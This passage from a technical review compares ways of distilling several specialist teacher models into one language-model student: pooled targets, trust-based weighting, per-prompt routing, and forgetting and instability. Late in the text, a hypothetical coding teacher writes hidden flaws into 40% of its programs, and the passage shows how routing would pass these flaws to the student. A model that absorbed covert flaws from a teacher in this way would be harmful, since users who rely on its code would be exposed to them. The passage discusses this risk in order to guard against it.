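In *WDL-OPD*, Ai, Li and colleagues (2026) train two policies together so that their equal geometric mixture matches a fixed teacher. The better of the two scored 68.5% on a mathematics test, compared with 63.0% for a policy distilled alone. The researchers warn that several of their comparisons also differ in starting models or training prompts, so they can't attribute the gains to the mixture.

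### Pooling three specialists

In *Distill What You Trust*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a student with three teachers that specialize in mathematics, code and following instructions. The student and teachers all come from one three-billion-parameter model. The student generates the text, and each token incurs a reverse KL penalty against every teacher. The target is therefore a token-level logarithmic pool, and the researchers vary its weights.

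TrustMOPD gives more weight to teachers that specialist training has changed more. At each token, it measures how far a teacher's log-probabilities have moved from those of the shared starting model, divides by that teacher's usual movement to get a score, and raises the score to the seventh power. A teacher whose score is 20% higher than another's therefore gets about 3.6 times the weight.

| Training prompts | Before training | Equal weights | TrustMOPD | One teacher, chosen by label |
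|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill each | 24.9 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 30.2 |
| Many combining two skills | 24.9 | 27.7 | 30.4 | – |

Using each specialist directly on its own subject scores 30.5, so equal weights recover only about half of the possible gain. Random weights do about as well. A likely reason is that an equal logarithmic pool of three specialists from one base reduces each one's reward to about a third of its strength. TrustMOPD recovers nearly all of the gain by giving almost all the weight to a single teacher. On instruction-following prompts, the matching teacher's average weight was 0.99.

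Sun and colleagues did not train on a linear pool, but their figures allow a rough comparison. Picking one of the three teachers at random for each response would score 27.0, the average of their overall scores. The equally weighted logarithmic pool scored 28.0 and 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 between runs. This is weak evidence for the logarithmic pool, though training itself could also have affected its scores.

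A developer should hesitate to use these weights for safety, because they depend on how much training changed a teacher, regardless of whether the change was good or bad. A specialist that learned a strong bad habit could get the most weight where that habit appears. A cautious teacher that stayed close to the starting model would then lose its veto there.

Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, ignore the size of the disagreement between teacher and student. They reward a token with +1 if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does and −1 if lower. With one teacher, this worked about as well as reverse KL, averaging 65.1 against 64.1 on mathematics tests for one pair of models. With several teachers, the method follows the direction they all agree on. If the teachers disagree, it follows the specialist for that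 subject, or makes no update when the conflict is strong. A teacher can still block a change, but a probability of 10^-20 has the same effect as one of 10^-6 if both are below the student's. Lin and colleagues report better results on mathematics and code than from using one teacher per prompt.

### Sending each prompt to one teacher

Large training runs mostly avoid pooling. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, trained its model MiMo-V2-Flash by a procedure that Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, set out in three stages:

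1. Fine-tune a general model.
2. Train a copy of it by reinforcement learning for each subject.
3. Let the general model write responses, and send each one to the specialist for its subject, which applies a reverse KL penalty at every token.

*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers used several teachers this way. It notes that most implementations choose the teacher by the prompt's subject label.

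Such routing gives one teacher a weight of one and the others zero, so the linear, logarithmic and harmonic pools all equal that teacher's distribution. The other specialists can't suppress a skill they never learned or dilute the expert's answers. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a run with twelve specialists, the compute needed to score responses also doesn't depend on the number of teachers, because each response goes to only one.

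Ma and colleagues compared routing with other ways of combining skills in a model with 30 billion parameters. They measured how much of each specialist's improvement the final model kept, averaged over mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Routed on-policy distillation kept 94%, joint reinforcement learning on all three subjects kept 88%, and fine-tuning on the specialists' responses kept 82%. Averaging the specialists' parameters kept only 33%, but another merging method kept 86%. MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks and scored 2.2 and 0.8 points lower on the other two.

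A prompt that spans subjects has no obvious teacher. Sun and colleagues give the example of a task that needs a mathematical derivation, a check in code and an answer in a set format. Routing such prompts to a single teacher plausibly hurts performance, but they did not measure this, because they left the routed method out when prompts combined skills. They did find that holding each teacher's weight constant through a response, instead of letting it vary, lowered the score by 0.9 points on the mixed prompts and by almost nothing on the others.

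Pooling every teacher on every prompt also has risks. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose student can end up worse than it started if it accepts all its teachers without checking their answers.

The greater loss from routing is protection against an unsafe teacher. Suppose that, for some prompt, a coding specialist writes a hidden flaw in 40% of its programs, and two other teachers do so once in a million. Routing the prompt to the specialist keeps the rate at 40%. An equal linear pool of the three teachers would lower it to 13%, and an equal logarithmic pool to about 0.01%. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) gives the other teachers some influence again by having them assess the same text, and gives more credit to tokens on which they agree with the specialist. But specialists trained from one base model may share its faults,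 and then their agreement is only weak evidence that the code is safe.

Teachers with different origins would be safer in that respect, but they can make distillation fail. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model that did not come from the student's starting model. The student then scored 51.6% on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 65.3% when it learned from the original specialist and 54.5% before distillation.

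A routed teacher can also serve as an anchor. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5, a later Xiaomi model, adds a reward for good outcomes to the distillation signal. A reward plus a reverse KL penalty towards the teacher is the standard objective with the teacher as the reference model. The developer therefore has several reference models but uses only one per prompt. One of the MiMo-V2.5 teachers is a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the student from drifting on prompts where the specialists would push it towards unfamiliar outputs.

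### Forgetting and unstable training

There is evidence that on-policy distillation, like reinforcement learning, preserves old skills better than supervised fine-tuning. Di and colleagues cite experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which students learning new tasks kept earlier skills under on-policy distillation but lost many of them under supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found more mixed results when they distilled four specialists, trained on two customer-service tasks and two games, into one student. The largest losses were in telecom support. The table shows the estimated chance, in percent, that four attempts at a telecom task all succeed.

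| Model | 8 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom specialist | 67.8 | 76.4 |
| Off-policy, telecom only | 67.7 | 74.7 |
| Off-policy, four tasks | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| On-policy, four tasks | 58.3 | 72.2 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 69.4 | 74.7 |

Used alone, on-policy distillation did better than off-policy distillation for the larger student but worse for the smaller one. On-policy reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. When Ma and colleagues trained one model on the three subjects in turn, its mathematics scores fell while it learned software engineering.

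Wang and colleagues hypothesize that off-policy distillation suffers because forward KL makes the student cover more kinds of behaviour than it has the capacity for. This hypothesis concerns the student's capacity, not the choice of pool, since every prompt in the experiment had a single specialist and logarithmic and linear pooling therefore gave the same target.

Di and colleagues offer an explanation that depends on the type of pool. A teacher that is uninformative on a prompt weakens a confident expert less in the logarithmic pool than in the linear one, so a student that learns from new teachers on-policy might keep more of an old skill. This could apply where the new teachers give feedback on the old prompts. But their theory gives each prompt its own target distribution, so learning one prompt can't damage the answer to another. Much of the forgetting in neural networks is damage of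 that kind, because all prompts share the same parameters.

For instability, they point to the logarithmic pool's vulnerability to a teacher that assigns extremely low probabilities, and cite the failed experiment with the larger mathematics teacher. Ma and colleagues observed that this teacher gave mostly negative feedback on the student's text. But it was the only teacher on those prompts, and the objective had no separate penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible student would therefore have copied the stronger teacher, so the experiment must have failed because training didn't reach its target. The way Ma and colleagues computed the update mattered more. The score fell to 51.6% when the update used only the token the student had written, and to 0.4% when it used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, although both versions aim at the same teacher.

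Training can also become unstable with closely related teachers. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) routed each prompt to one of three specialists and used a scheduler to adjust how much training each subject received. In one run, the student's divergence from the coding teacher jumped to about 30 times its usual level within a dozen steps. In response, the scheduler nearly doubled code's share of training and kept it high after code was no longer the worst subject.

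Di and colleagues cite other work in which instability starts late in long responses and spreads back towards the beginning. They suggest this may happen because, as they show, a logarithmic pool can come to favour a wrong first token as responses get longer. That reversal occurs only when whole responses are pooled, so the explanation doesn't fit methods that update each token using only that token's log-probabilities.
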